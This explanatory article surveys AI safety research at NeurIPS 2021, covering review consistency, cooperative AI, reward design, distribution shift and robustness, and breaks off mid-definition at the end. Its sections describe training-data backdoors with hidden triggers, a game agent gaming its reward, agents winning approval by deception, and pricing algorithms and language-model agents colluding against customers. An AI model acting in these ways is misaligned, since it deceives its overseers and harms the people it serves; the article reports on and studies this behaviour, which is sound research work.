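# AI safety research at NeurIPS 2021: cooperation, distribution shift and explanation

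## What was NeurIPS 2021, and what did its researchers mean by safety?

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a leading annual meeting in machine learning, the field in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The thirty-fifth conference was held entirely online from 6 to 14 December 2021. In *Highlights and Updates on Virtual NeurIPS 2021*, Ranzato and Sejnowski (2021) gave attendees' health as the reason for another virtual year and announced that the 2022 conference would return to an in-person event, in New Orleans. Tutorials were scheduled for 6 December, the main programme for 7 to 10 December, and workshops for 13 and 14 December (NeurIPS, 2021).

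Researchers submitted 9,122 papers to the main conference. The programme chairs accepted 2,334 of them (25.6%), according to their later paper, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Of the accepted papers, 55 received a full talk, 260 received a short "spotlight" and the other 2,019 appeared as posters.

### Main papers and workshop papers

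Main-conference papers went through four months of review. Authors submitted them anonymously by 28 May, and by early August nearly every paper had at least three reviews. Authors then had a week to reply, and reviewers discussed each paper among themselves and with the authors. An area chair recommended a decision, which more senior chairs could revise. More than 8,000 reviewers and 708 area chairs took part.

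Workshops are one-day meetings on a single subject, each with its own organisers, speakers and call for papers. Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops*, reported choosing 60 from 131 proposals. NeurIPS (2021) asked organisers for schedules that encourage "lively debates" and new ideas. Workshop papers tend to be shorter than main conference papers and to be reviewed less thoroughly. Organisers also commonly treat accepted papers as non-archival, so researchers can still submit the same work to a journal or a later conference. A workshop paper is therefore often an early version of the work, and its acceptance is weaker evidence that anyone has checked the result closely.

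Five of the 60 workshops bear most directly on safety:

- Cooperative AI (14 December) dealt with how to give AI systems an incentive to cooperate, and how to get them to coordinate once they have one, as its organisers put it in *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021).
- The Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning Systems, or PERLS (14 December), brought computer scientists together with researchers in law, economics and policy to ask who should specify and oversee systems that learn by trial and error. It was tiny: PERLS Group (2021) lists six submissions and five acceptances.
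- Distribution Shifts (13 December) concerned models that meet data unlike the data they learned from.
- XAI4Debugging (14 December) asked whether explanations of a model's behaviour help developers to find and repair its faults. "XAI" is short for explainable AI.
- Human-Centered AI (13 December) sought systems that extend people's abilities and leave people in control, according to ISPR's *Call* (2021), a notice for prospective authors.

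### The basic concepts

A machine learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers fit the weights to training data, such as chest X-rays that doctors have labelled as healthy or diseased. They then measure the model's accuracy on test data, which they held back from training. Both sets usually come from the same source, so a good test score is evidence that the model will do well on similar data, but very little evidence of how it will do on different data.

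Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *Connecting Methods and Applications*, by the organisers of the Distribution Shifts workshop, gives the example of medical models that fail systematically on patients from a different hospital. Such failures often come from a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Suppose one hospital treats the sickest patients and stamps its X-rays with a particular mark. A model can score well by relying on the mark, and it will continue to do so at a hospital where the mark is unrelated to how sick the patients are.

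Robustness is how well a model keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs. Hostile inputs include adversarial examples, which are altered on purpose to make a model err. Researchers mostly study a restricted form of the problem. Given a model f, an input x and its correct label y, an attacker may add to x a change δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most a small limit ε. The attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y. On a photograph, ε can be so small that a person sees no difference.

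Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs. One common tool is feature attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as a pixel in an image, by how much it contributed to the output.

Reinforcement learning works without labelled examples. An agent (a program that makes a series of decisions) acts in an environment, and a reward function returns a number r_t after each step t. Training adjusts the agent to maximise the expected total r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A human designer usually writes the reward function, and training pushes the agent towards a high score under that function as written, even if it doesn't match what the designer intended.

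### A roadmap for ML safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave the fullest statement that year of what "safety" meant in machine learning. The four researchers, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, defined ML safety as research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe ones. They sorted the open problems into four areas.

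For Hendrycks and colleagues, robustness covered both accidents and attacks. Their example of an accident was a driverless car misreading a stop sign. The car has to recognise signs that are tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs, and ignore one that is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and the researchers noted that even enormous collections of driving data had not covered them all. On attacks, they thought the field focused too much on the small-ε problem, in which an attacker may change an input only slightly. Malware writers, for example, only need to get past the detector, so they have no reason to keep their program nearly identical to a harmless one.

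Monitoring means spotting hazards in a model that is already built or in use. One such hazard is a backdoor, which an attacker creates by slipping a few poisoned examples into the training data. The finished model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A face-recognition lock with a backdoor might admit anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery. Ordinary testing would almost never reveal the backdoor, because testers do not know what the trigger is.

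Alignment is the problem of building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Hendrycks and colleagues recalled an agent in a boat-racing game that got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. The score was a proxy for racing well, but the agent had learned to raise it without racing well. The researchers called this proxy gaming and noted that human approval can be gamed too, since an agent can win approval by deceiving people.

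They first called the remaining area "external safety" and later renamed it "systemic safety". It covers the surroundings in which people run AI systems. A model with excellent goals is still dangerous if intruders can take over the computer it runs on, so the researchers proposed using machine learning to find and patch insecure code. They also proposed forecasting tools for political leaders in a crisis, an idea they called speculative.

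Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned cooperation between AI systems in only one sentence, writing that using machine learning to help cooperation "may emerge as a research area". The Cooperative AI workshop was already in its second year.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued for starting this work early, partly because design choices are hard to change later. They cited a 1984 report on aircraft procurement, which estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They also pointed to the internet, which was designed without security in mind and which engineers have been patching ever since. Flaws in safety ideas can also take time to find, just as mathematicians accepted a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for years before anyone found the error. Nor do ordinary software engineering methods carry over, they argued, because a programmer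 can read code and fix the faulty line, whereas a network's behaviour depends on millions of weights that no one can read in that way, and new abilities can appear unplanned as models grow. Finally, competition can lead companies to neglect safety. Boeing, racing a rival, cut corners on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators tend to act only after such a disaster, but companies would have less excuse to skip safety methods if the field had already developed them.

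The case relies on analogy, especially in the 75% figure, which is about aeroplanes. The point about software is the strongest of the three because it is based on properties of neural networks themselves.

### Did the conference respond to the roadmap?

Nearly all of the work at NeurIPS 2021 was done too early to be a response to the four areas, though the areas fit the programme well.

| Date (2021) | Event |
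|---|---|
| 28 May | Deadline for main-conference papers |
| 22 June | Deadline for workshop proposals |
| 21 July | Workshop organisers learn the outcome |
| 20 September | Deadline for XAI4Debugging papers |
| 25 September | Deadline for Cooperative AI and Human-Centered AI papers |
| 28 September | Roadmap appears online; main-conference authors learn the outcome |
| 8 October | Deadline for Distribution Shifts papers |
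| 6–14 December | Conference |

Main-conference authors had finished their papers four months before the roadmap came out, and the workshop chairs had chosen the workshops by July. Of the four workshops whose paper deadlines are known, only Distribution Shifts was still accepting submissions when the roadmap came out, and it closed ten days later. Authors with an accepted main-conference paper could revise it until 26 October, which left time to add a citation but hardly enough to take up a new problem. Some of them may have seen a draft of the roadmap, and it came from the same research community, so shared influences are likely. The roadmap also cites a paper from the conference, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

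It is better read as a description of existing work and a list of gaps. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rated twelve problems by how neglected they were. Adversarial robustness was the only one they placed among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. The most neglected, in their view, were machine learning for cybersecurity, the unintended consequences of pursuing a proxy goal, and "value clarification", meaning building systems that help people work out what their goals should be.

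### How steady was the reviewers' judgement?

Reviewers and chairs chose the main-conference papers, and in 2021 the programme chairs measured how much that choice depended on who happened to do the reviewing. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and sent the two copies of each to separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. Beygelzimer and colleagues still had 882 of these pairs under review when the first reviews went out to authors.

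The committees reached opposite verdicts on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. If each had accepted papers at random at the experiment's average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. The committees therefore did better than chance, but were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The 23% slightly understates the disagreement because it counts the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the figure is about 27%.

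The disagreement is larger as a share of accepted papers. The two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 of these cases the other committee rejected the paper. So about half of the accepted papers would change if the chairs ran the process again with different reviewers. Rejections were more consistent, since a paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three.

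Much of the disagreement was noise around the acceptance threshold. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reports that when the chairs asked area chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had caught an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. One weakness of the experiment is that some authors focused on answering the more favorable reviews; for 50 pairs, they commented only on the copy with the higher average score. Even so, the rate of disagreement was close to the 25.9% from a similar experiment in 2014, when the conference was far smaller. Acceptance at NeurIPS is a reasonable sign that a paper is not poor, but it is a bad way to tell a good paper from a slightly better one.

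The conference also ran an ethics review for the second year. Any reviewer could flag a paper, and two specialists from a pool of 105 normally then commented on it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) described the aim as "educational, not prohibitive", and the results were consistent with that. Reviewers flagged about 265 papers, just under 3% of submissions. The chairs accepted eight on condition that the authors made specific changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected one on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

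Flagging was even less consistent than reviewing. Of the duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Some reviewers flagged papers just because they disliked them. Papers that used datasets already withdrawn for ethical reasons went unflagged until the chairs ran a keyword search late in the process.

The review form listed seven categories of concern, including privacy, discrimination, legal compliance and harmful applications. None explicitly covered rare accidents or systems that pursue the wrong goal. A reviewer in 2021 could therefore flag a face-recognition paper for lacking its subjects' consent, but had no obvious category for most of what Hendrycks and colleagues meant by safety.

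Hendrycks and his co-authors had kept their larger worries in the background of the roadmap. Its appendix ranks problems partly by whether progress would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes", with little discussion of what these might be. Hendrycks later explained, in a post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, that the roadmap was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

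NeurIPS 2022 included an ML Safety workshop built on the same four areas, with cooperative AI now among the examples of systemic safety. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $100,000 in prizes and reserved half for authors who explained how their work related to that risk.

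## How can learning agents cooperate, and who decides what they are rewarded for?

The Cooperative AI workshop had two subjects, incentives and coordination. Agents' interests may partly conflict, and even agents that all want to cooperate need shared conventions, a common language and a division of labour. The organisers were Edward Hughes and Kalesha Bullard of DeepMind, Natasha Jaques of Google Brain and UC Berkeley, Noam Brown of Facebook AI Research, and Jakob Foerster. The talks listed in *Cooperative AI Workshops* include Nika Haghtalab's on incentives in collaborative machine learning, Bo An's on learning to coordinate in complex environments, and Dorsa Sadigh's on the role of conventions when people and AI systems interact.

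### Two fair agents, no agreement

Most earlier research on cooperation between learning agents used games like the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies bargaining problems, where several agreements would benefit both sides but each side prefers a different one. In one of its games, two players choose between A and B at the same time. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

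| | Column player picks A | Column player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Row player picks A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row player picks B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent trained to maximise the total payoff picks A, because 4 + 1 = 5 is more than 2 + 2 = 4. An agent trained to make the smaller payoff as large as possible picks B, because 2 is more than 1. Neither rule is selfish, but if the row player follows the first and the column player the second, both get nothing. A third rule, which maximises the product of the players' average payoffs, favours tossing a coin between A and B. The coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, while A and B each score 4.

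The problem arises because the payoffs are asymmetric. If the two agreements had payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), every impartial rule would recommend the coin toss. Real negotiations are rarely so symmetric, and Stastny and colleagues had in mind companies that train negotiating agents separately and release them without first agreeing on a rule.

The researchers trained agents in four games with two kinds of algorithm. One, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), adjusts an agent's strategy to account for how the other agent will learn in response. The other is a version of tit-for-tat, in which the agent follows a cooperative strategy that maximises some measure of joint welfare and switches to a punishment strategy when its partner seems to defect. They then paired agents from separate training runs. In the prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, these pairs usually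 cooperated. In the two asymmetric bargaining games, scores dropped a little when both agents had the same welfare measure and a lot when they had different ones.

One of the bargaining games was a harder coin game on a grid. Both players must step on some coins together to collect them, and these joint coins benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also collect coins of its own colour alone. The total reward is highest if both players always go for the joint coins, but under a measure that penalises inequality, the worse-off player can occasionally take a coin of its own colour instead. The tit-for-tat agents sometimes classed these moves as defection and punished them.

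To remedy this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable welfare measures instead of one. Before punishing its partner, an agent checks whether the partner is following a different measure. If so, it draws again from its own list. In the harder coin game, where 1 is the best possible score under at least one of the measures, a mismatched pair with fixed measures scored 0.12. Making only the equality-minded agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making only the total-maximising agent flexible raised it to 0.91. But when the two players swapped measures, the inflexible pair already scored 0.92, so a mismatch doesn't always do much harm. The researchers discarded some training runs in which agents had not learned the intended behaviour, so the scores describe training that went well.

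An agent that accepts either measure will follow the equality measure whenever its partner accepts nothing else, so each developer has a reason to make its own agent insist on one measure. Stastny and colleagues showed that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose two agreements are equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If one player follows the first agreement and the other follows the second, neither player can get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two agreements. An agent designed to beat that limit against both kinds of partner is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, and other agents can exploit it. All of this assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards, which real negotiators often have good reason to hide.

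### Working with a stranger

Agents with identical goals can still fail to cooperate if they have never trained together. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a new partner without practising together first. The usual training method is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself and picks up habits that only its copies share. In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup, self-play agents learned to use one particular pot. When such an agent was paired with a person who was filling a different pot, it waited for soup but never got any. This is a case of distribution shift in which the partner is unfamiliar, rather than the data.

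Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, tried to prepare an agent for strangers by training it with a varied group of partners. They first trained five agents, each playing with a copy of itself, and replaced the ordinary reward R with

R − α log π̄(a|s),

where π̄(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, averaged over the five agents. An action that few of them take has a small π̄, so the second term pays a larger bonus for it. The weight α sets how much variety counts against making soup. The researchers saved each agent at a beginner, middle and best stage, which gave fifteen partners. They then trained a final agent with these partners, choosing more often the ones it did badly with. Without that step, training would favour the easy partners, because they bring in the most reward.

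The team tested the agent in five kitchens. Each soup earned 20 points, and a game lasted 400 steps, or about a minute. The new agent outscored five other methods in every kitchen when paired with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human play. With real people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, it had the highest average score of the five methods tested and did about as well as pairs of humans. It was also more flexible. In one kitchen, agents from two older methods carried soup only one way around a ring, while the new agent went either way depending on where the person stood.

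The human comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues took the human scores for those two older methods from an earlier study with different players. The role of variety is also less clear than the method's name suggests. At the value of α they used in most kitchens, the bonus raised their measure of variety only modestly, and in one kitchen variety fell from 0.878 to 0.840. At the highest α, variety in another kitchen reached 1.791, almost the maximum for a game with six actions (ln 6 ≈ 1.792), so the average behaviour of those agents was nearly random.

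Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the agent's expected score with a person. If the person's probability of taking each action is always within a fraction ε of some training partner's, the expected score is above C(1 − ε)^T, where C is the agent's worst score with any training partner and T is the number of steps. But with ε at 1% and T = 400, the bound is under 2% of C, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

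### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Sellers that collude to keep prices high are also cooperating, and their customers pay more as a result. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, asked whether pricing algorithms that learn to collude in training would still collude with an unfamiliar rival. Eschenbaum and Zahn had presented the work at the PERLS workshop.

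In their simulated market, two sellers each choose one of 20 prices every round. Both use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price, given the last prices both sellers charged, and corrects the table after every round. Nobody instructs the algorithms to collude. The researchers measured collusion with the index

M = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_C − π_N),

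where π̄ is the sellers' average profit, π_N their profit under ordinary competition and π_C their profit if they set prices as a single firm. M is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel.

After training together, the algorithms scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on the index. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Human cartels keep prices high in much the same way. The researchers then paired one seller from each of two training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Collusion vanished, and on average the sellers priced competitively. When the new rival also had different costs, the index was on average 72% lower than in training.

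The algorithms had learned strategies that fitted only their training partner. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but respond differently to a price cut, so a seller from one pair and a seller from the other had no shared way of returning to that price. Eschenbaum and colleagues recognised this as the zero-shot coordination problem, though here the failure benefits customers. Letting the algorithms keep learning in the market restored much of the collusion, but slowly. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, far more than a firm could run with real customers.

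They also found that collusion lasted when each algorithm was given only its own previous price. This restriction forced it to learn a simpler strategy, and whatever collusion arose in training carried over almost unchanged to new rivals. Collusion reached high levels in only some of the markets, mainly those where the sellers' costs were higher. Still, the result suggests that regulators should watch for competitors agreeing on how to design their algorithms, even if the firms never discuss prices.

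Language models have since weakened the reassuring half of this result. Because they need no long training in the market, Fish and colleagues tested whether they would collude without being told to, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language-model agents colluded readily, but pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent prevented collusion because the Q-learning agent could not interpret the other's price signals. Regulators might therefore encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) studied agents with only a limited number of rounds to adapt to an unfamiliar opponent. When sellers had equal costs, all three types of algorithm in the study, including Q-learning and language models, had at least one equilibrium with collusive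 prices. Firms would not necessarily reach that equilibrium, but an unfamiliar rival is no longer much protection against collusion by itself.

Pricing is one case of a wider concern about what happens when AI systems interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which sponsored the 2021 workshop, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a catalogue of dangers that arise only through such interaction, or that become much harder to address or different in kind because of it. The foundation said these dangers had been studied too little, partly because researchers are still far from solving the simpler problem of making a single advanced system behave safely, and called for urgent work because AI is progressing so quickly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes conflict, collusion and cascading failures among the risks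 of interaction. One expert feared losing track of millions of autonomous agents, while another saw interaction as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate danger.

### Who chooses the reward?

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the agents would be rewarded for. The PERLS workshop questioned who should make that decision when a system affects the public. PERLS Group invited papers on three subjects:

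- **Vagueness and specification:** to use reinforcement learning at all, designers must reduce a messy situation to actions, observations and rewards, often without any agreed standard for how the system ought to behave.
- **Legitimacy, accountability and feedback:** who should be able to oversee a system, and how much say the people it affects should have in judging it.
- **Tools for democratisation:** which laws, standards or technical methods could put such systems under democratic control.

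Besides the collusion study, the five accepted papers included one on environmental policy and one on fairness in online marketplaces.

The workshop opened with talks by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, *RL Fictions* (2021), and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, *Assumptions of Making Things Computable* (2021). Hildebrandt's slides begin with the claim that "things that matter are not computable", but designers can make them computable in more than one way. A video site that wants satisfied viewers, for example, has to count something, such as minutes watched or survey answers, and each measure leads to a different system. Hildebrandt called such choices political and wanted the people affected to take part in them. In its announcement of the talk, Hildebrandt's research group in Brussels, LSTS (2021), added that before weighing costs and benefits, one should ask which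 problems a system solves, which it leaves unsolved and which it creates.

On this view, the law should limit the reward functions that designers may choose, but should not pick the goal. The law also rewards companies, sometimes for the wrong things, and Hildebrandt presented the European Union's proposed AI Act as a way to change those incentives. Hildebrandt objected to a new draft of the Act that left out general-purpose AI, arguing that developers who built on such systems would be responsible for design decisions made by the largest technology companies. The slides do not specify how the public would take part in choosing a reward.

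### Tasks that no reward can express

Hildebrandt was also sceptical of the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, presented at the main conference. They considered Markov reward, the standard kind, which depends on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier. A task could be a set of acceptable policies (a policy fixes what the agent does in each situation), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. They proved that some tasks of each kind cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

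One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one situation. For instance, an agent might move back and forth between two rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2. It should press 1 in the first room and 2 in the second, or the reverse. The buttons give rewards x₁ and x₂ in the first room and y₁ and y₂ in the second. The agent multiplies rewards in the second room by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, because they come a step later. Each round trip is then worth x + γy, where x and y are the rewards for the buttons it presses.

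- Pressing 1 then 2 must beat pressing 1 twice, so y₂ > y₁.
- Pressing 2 then 1 must also beat pressing 1 twice, so x₂ > x₁.
- But then pressing 2 twice earns the most of all, and the task forbids it.

No choice of reward values avoids this, because the reward in one room cannot depend on what the agent did in the other. A designer could let the reward depend on the agent's history, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning becomes difficult. A more familiar task of this kind is to cross a grid by moving in any one direction and never changing it.

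Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found that, in nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. The share of sets that could not be expressed grew as the policies within them became less alike. They also gave an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write the right one.

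Some counterexamples are less worrying than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which two policies differ only in a situation that the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish them, but in practice this would hardly matter. Using a reward made up of several numbers also partly solves the problem. Someone still has to decide which policies are acceptable, but according to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), such a reward can always pick out the chosen set, as long as the policies involve no randomness.

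### When the reward pays for harm

A reward can also be easy to write and still encourage the wrong behaviour. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, which people play by typing commands. Students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling morally significant events by severity, from 1 to 3. Murder, for example, counted as 3 and theft as 2. In expert players' solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels.

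The team then added a filter to an existing game-playing agent. A language model suggests commands, and the agent estimates the value Q of each one and prefers the highest. The filter passes each command, written as a short sentence beginning with "I", to a second language model trained to recognise wrongdoing. If that model's score exceeds a threshold, the filter subtracts 10 from Q, which in effect bans the command without changing the agent's original reward.

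| Agent | Immorality per game | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| With filter | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| With filter using the students' own labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The immorality score adds up the severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others. The filter cut it by 39% (the paper's text also gives a figure of 64%, which its tables don't support), with almost no loss of progress. About half of the total reduction came from two of the 25 games, and in three games the score went up. The agents completed less than 4% of what remained of each game, so the study provides little evidence of how much a filter would hinder a competent player, who may have to do something harmful to finish.

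In the last row of the table, perfect labels removed nearly all of the harm, which suggests that the model's judgement was the weak point. The model was right on only 63.4% of a set of difficult moral questions, and it judged a command before its consequences were known. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried taking 0.5 points off the reward for each immoral act, but this left the immorality score at 1.26 even with perfect labels. They based the labels on several ethical traditions and marked an act as immoral if it had a bad side, even where something else might justify it. They said that the labels were not fixed moral truths and strongly discouraged using them in a deployed system.

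## What happens when a model meets data unlike its training data?

The Distribution Shifts workshop, or DistShift, brought together researchers who design methods for handling shifts and people who encounter them in fields such as medicine, conservation, education and criminal justice. In *Connecting Methods and Applications*, the organisers welcomed papers that described a real shift without proposing a new algorithm to fix it. Speakers included Ernest Mwebaze of Sunbird AI, a non-profit, and Suchi Saria, who studies machine learning in healthcare. NeurIPS's *Future directions for tackling distribution shifts* (2021) lists three academics on the closing panel alongside Andrew Beck, a pathologist who co-founded the company PathAI.

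### The same model in a different mix of hospitals

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of hospital A's patients and 30% of hospital B's. If 90% of the data come from A, its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If a health service then uses it on equal numbers of patients from each hospital, the overall error rises to 17.5%, even though the error rate at each hospital is unchanged.

Importance weighting is the classic remedy. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each example. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by its group's share of the data in use, divided by the group's share of the training data. Hospital A's examples get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and hospital B's get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error on the training data is then 17.5%, the same as the error in use, and fixing mistakes at hospital B reduces the loss by more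 than it did before. The method requires the developer to know the future mix of patients, and the training data must include some patients from every group.

### Why the weights can lose their effect

Earlier researchers had found that importance weights have almost no effect in networks large enough to classify every training example correctly. In the workshop paper *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss function.

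With two classes, let z be the margin, which is positive when the model is right and grows as it becomes more confident. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) when z is large. A weight of 5 turns this into 5e^(−z), which is the same as subtracting about 1.6 from the margin, because ln 5 ≈ 1.6. Once the model classifies every example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making all the margins larger, so a fixed difference of 1.6 matters less and less.

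A linear classifier separates the classes with a straight boundary, and ends up with the one that leaves the widest gap between them. Giving some examples more weight cannot move this boundary, because giving an example a weight of 5 is like adding four more copies of it in the same place, which doesn't change the gap.

Wang and colleagues proposed a loss that shrinks more slowly, like 1/z^α for a large margin z. With α = 1, an example of weight 5 has a loss of 5/z, so it needs five times the margin to reach the same loss as an example of weight 1. That ratio stays the same as the margins grow, so the weights continue to influence the decision boundary.

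The researchers also proved a result for linear classifiers on simplified data, in which one class has τ times as many training examples as the other but both are equally common when the classifier is used. With the new loss and a suitable weight, the error can fall to zero as the dataset and the number of input features grow. The widest-gap classifier still gets at least one case in eight wrong if the imbalance is severe enough. The suitable weight for the rarer class is about τ³, compared with τ under the classical formula. If the imbalance is ten to one, the weight should be about 1,000 instead of 10, because the two classes influence the classifier about equally during training only at the larger weight.

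The team tested neural networks on two image datasets. One contained photographs of cats and dogs, with ten cats for every dog in training. The other contained portraits in four groups by hair colour and sex, the smallest of which had 33 training images. With weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy on both datasets, by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Stopping training early also restored some of the weights' effect under cross-entropy, and a rival loss did 2% better than the new one on the cats and dogs after extensive tuning.

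### When the model should ask a doctor

Weighting training examples can't help with a population that is absent from the training data. A model could still be safe to use if it detected unfamiliar cases and passed them to a person. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested this on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, which was also on the workshop's schedule. They trained models on 35,126 retina images from the United States and tested them on 2,929 from India, which came from a different population and were taken with different cameras.

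Each model gave a diagnosis and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The researchers removed the most uncertain cases, to simulate referring them to a doctor, and scored the model on the rest using the AUC, for which guessing gives 50%. The AUC is the probability that a model rates a random eye with sight-threatening disease as more likely to be diseased than a random eye without it.

| Model and test images | No referrals | 50% referred | 70% referred |
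|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, US | 87.4% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| Standard network, India | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% |
| Best method after referral, India | 93.2% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Without referrals, the standard network did better on the Indian images than on the American ones. Almost every method met the British health service's minimum standard on the Indian images, while only two met it on the American ones. A hospital that checked only these results would have concluded that the models worked well despite the shift. But as the standard network referred more of the cases with uncertain predictions, its AUC on the remaining Indian patients fell almost to the level of guessing, a worse result than if it had referred patients at random.

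Most of the twelve methods had this problem. The best one in the table averages three networks, each of which learns a range of plausible values for every weight instead of a single value. But single networks of this type gave poor uncertainty estimates in a second test, where Band and colleagues trained models on mild and moderate disease and tested them on severe cases, so the method is not a general solution. Those networks missed some diagnoses with high confidence, so no doctor would have seen those cases. In the Indian test, the problem looks smaller when measured by plain accuracy. The standard network's accuracy stayed between 85% and 88% at all three referral rates, and several other methods improved slightly.

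### Two competitions

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021) released data from real services for three tasks: predicting the weather, translating text and predicting how vehicles will move. Most earlier work had relied on small image datasets, and they wanted researchers to move beyond these. The data became the basis of a NeurIPS competition, the Shifts Challenge. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, the development phase had 50 participants and the final evaluation had 17 teams and individuals. The organisers named winners for weather and vehicle motion but not for translation, because no translation entry beat their benchmark. With so few finalists across three tasks, the translation result is only weak evidence that better methods could not be found.

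A second NeurIPS competition tested domain adaptation, in which a model learns from labelled images of one kind and has to adjust to unlabelled images of another. *VisDA-2021 Competition* (2021) describes test images with new viewpoints, new backgrounds and lower quality. The test set could also lack some of the training categories and include new ones. Tayyab and Chua (2021), in *Pre-Training Transformers for Domain Adaptation*, won with 56.29% accuracy. They used BEiT, a vision model already trained on a large collection of images.

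The ML Safety Newsletter reported that the winners used BEiT off the shelf, with no domain adaptation method. Tayyab and Chua wrote that they applied it to the new images "in a semi-supervised manner", so they may have used the unlabelled images. Either way, a good general-purpose model beat methods designed for the problem, but it still got more than 40% of the images wrong.

### A minimum size for smooth models

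Adversarial examples exploit models whose output changes sharply after a tiny change to the input. A smoother model would be harder to fool. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, an award-winning paper at the main conference, proved that a model that fits its training data closely can be smooth only if it is very large. Their law is

Lip(f) ≳ ε√(nd/p).

- f is the trained model, treated as a function that turns an input into a number.
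- Lip(f), its Lipschitz constant, is the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. A smooth model has a small Lipschitz constant.
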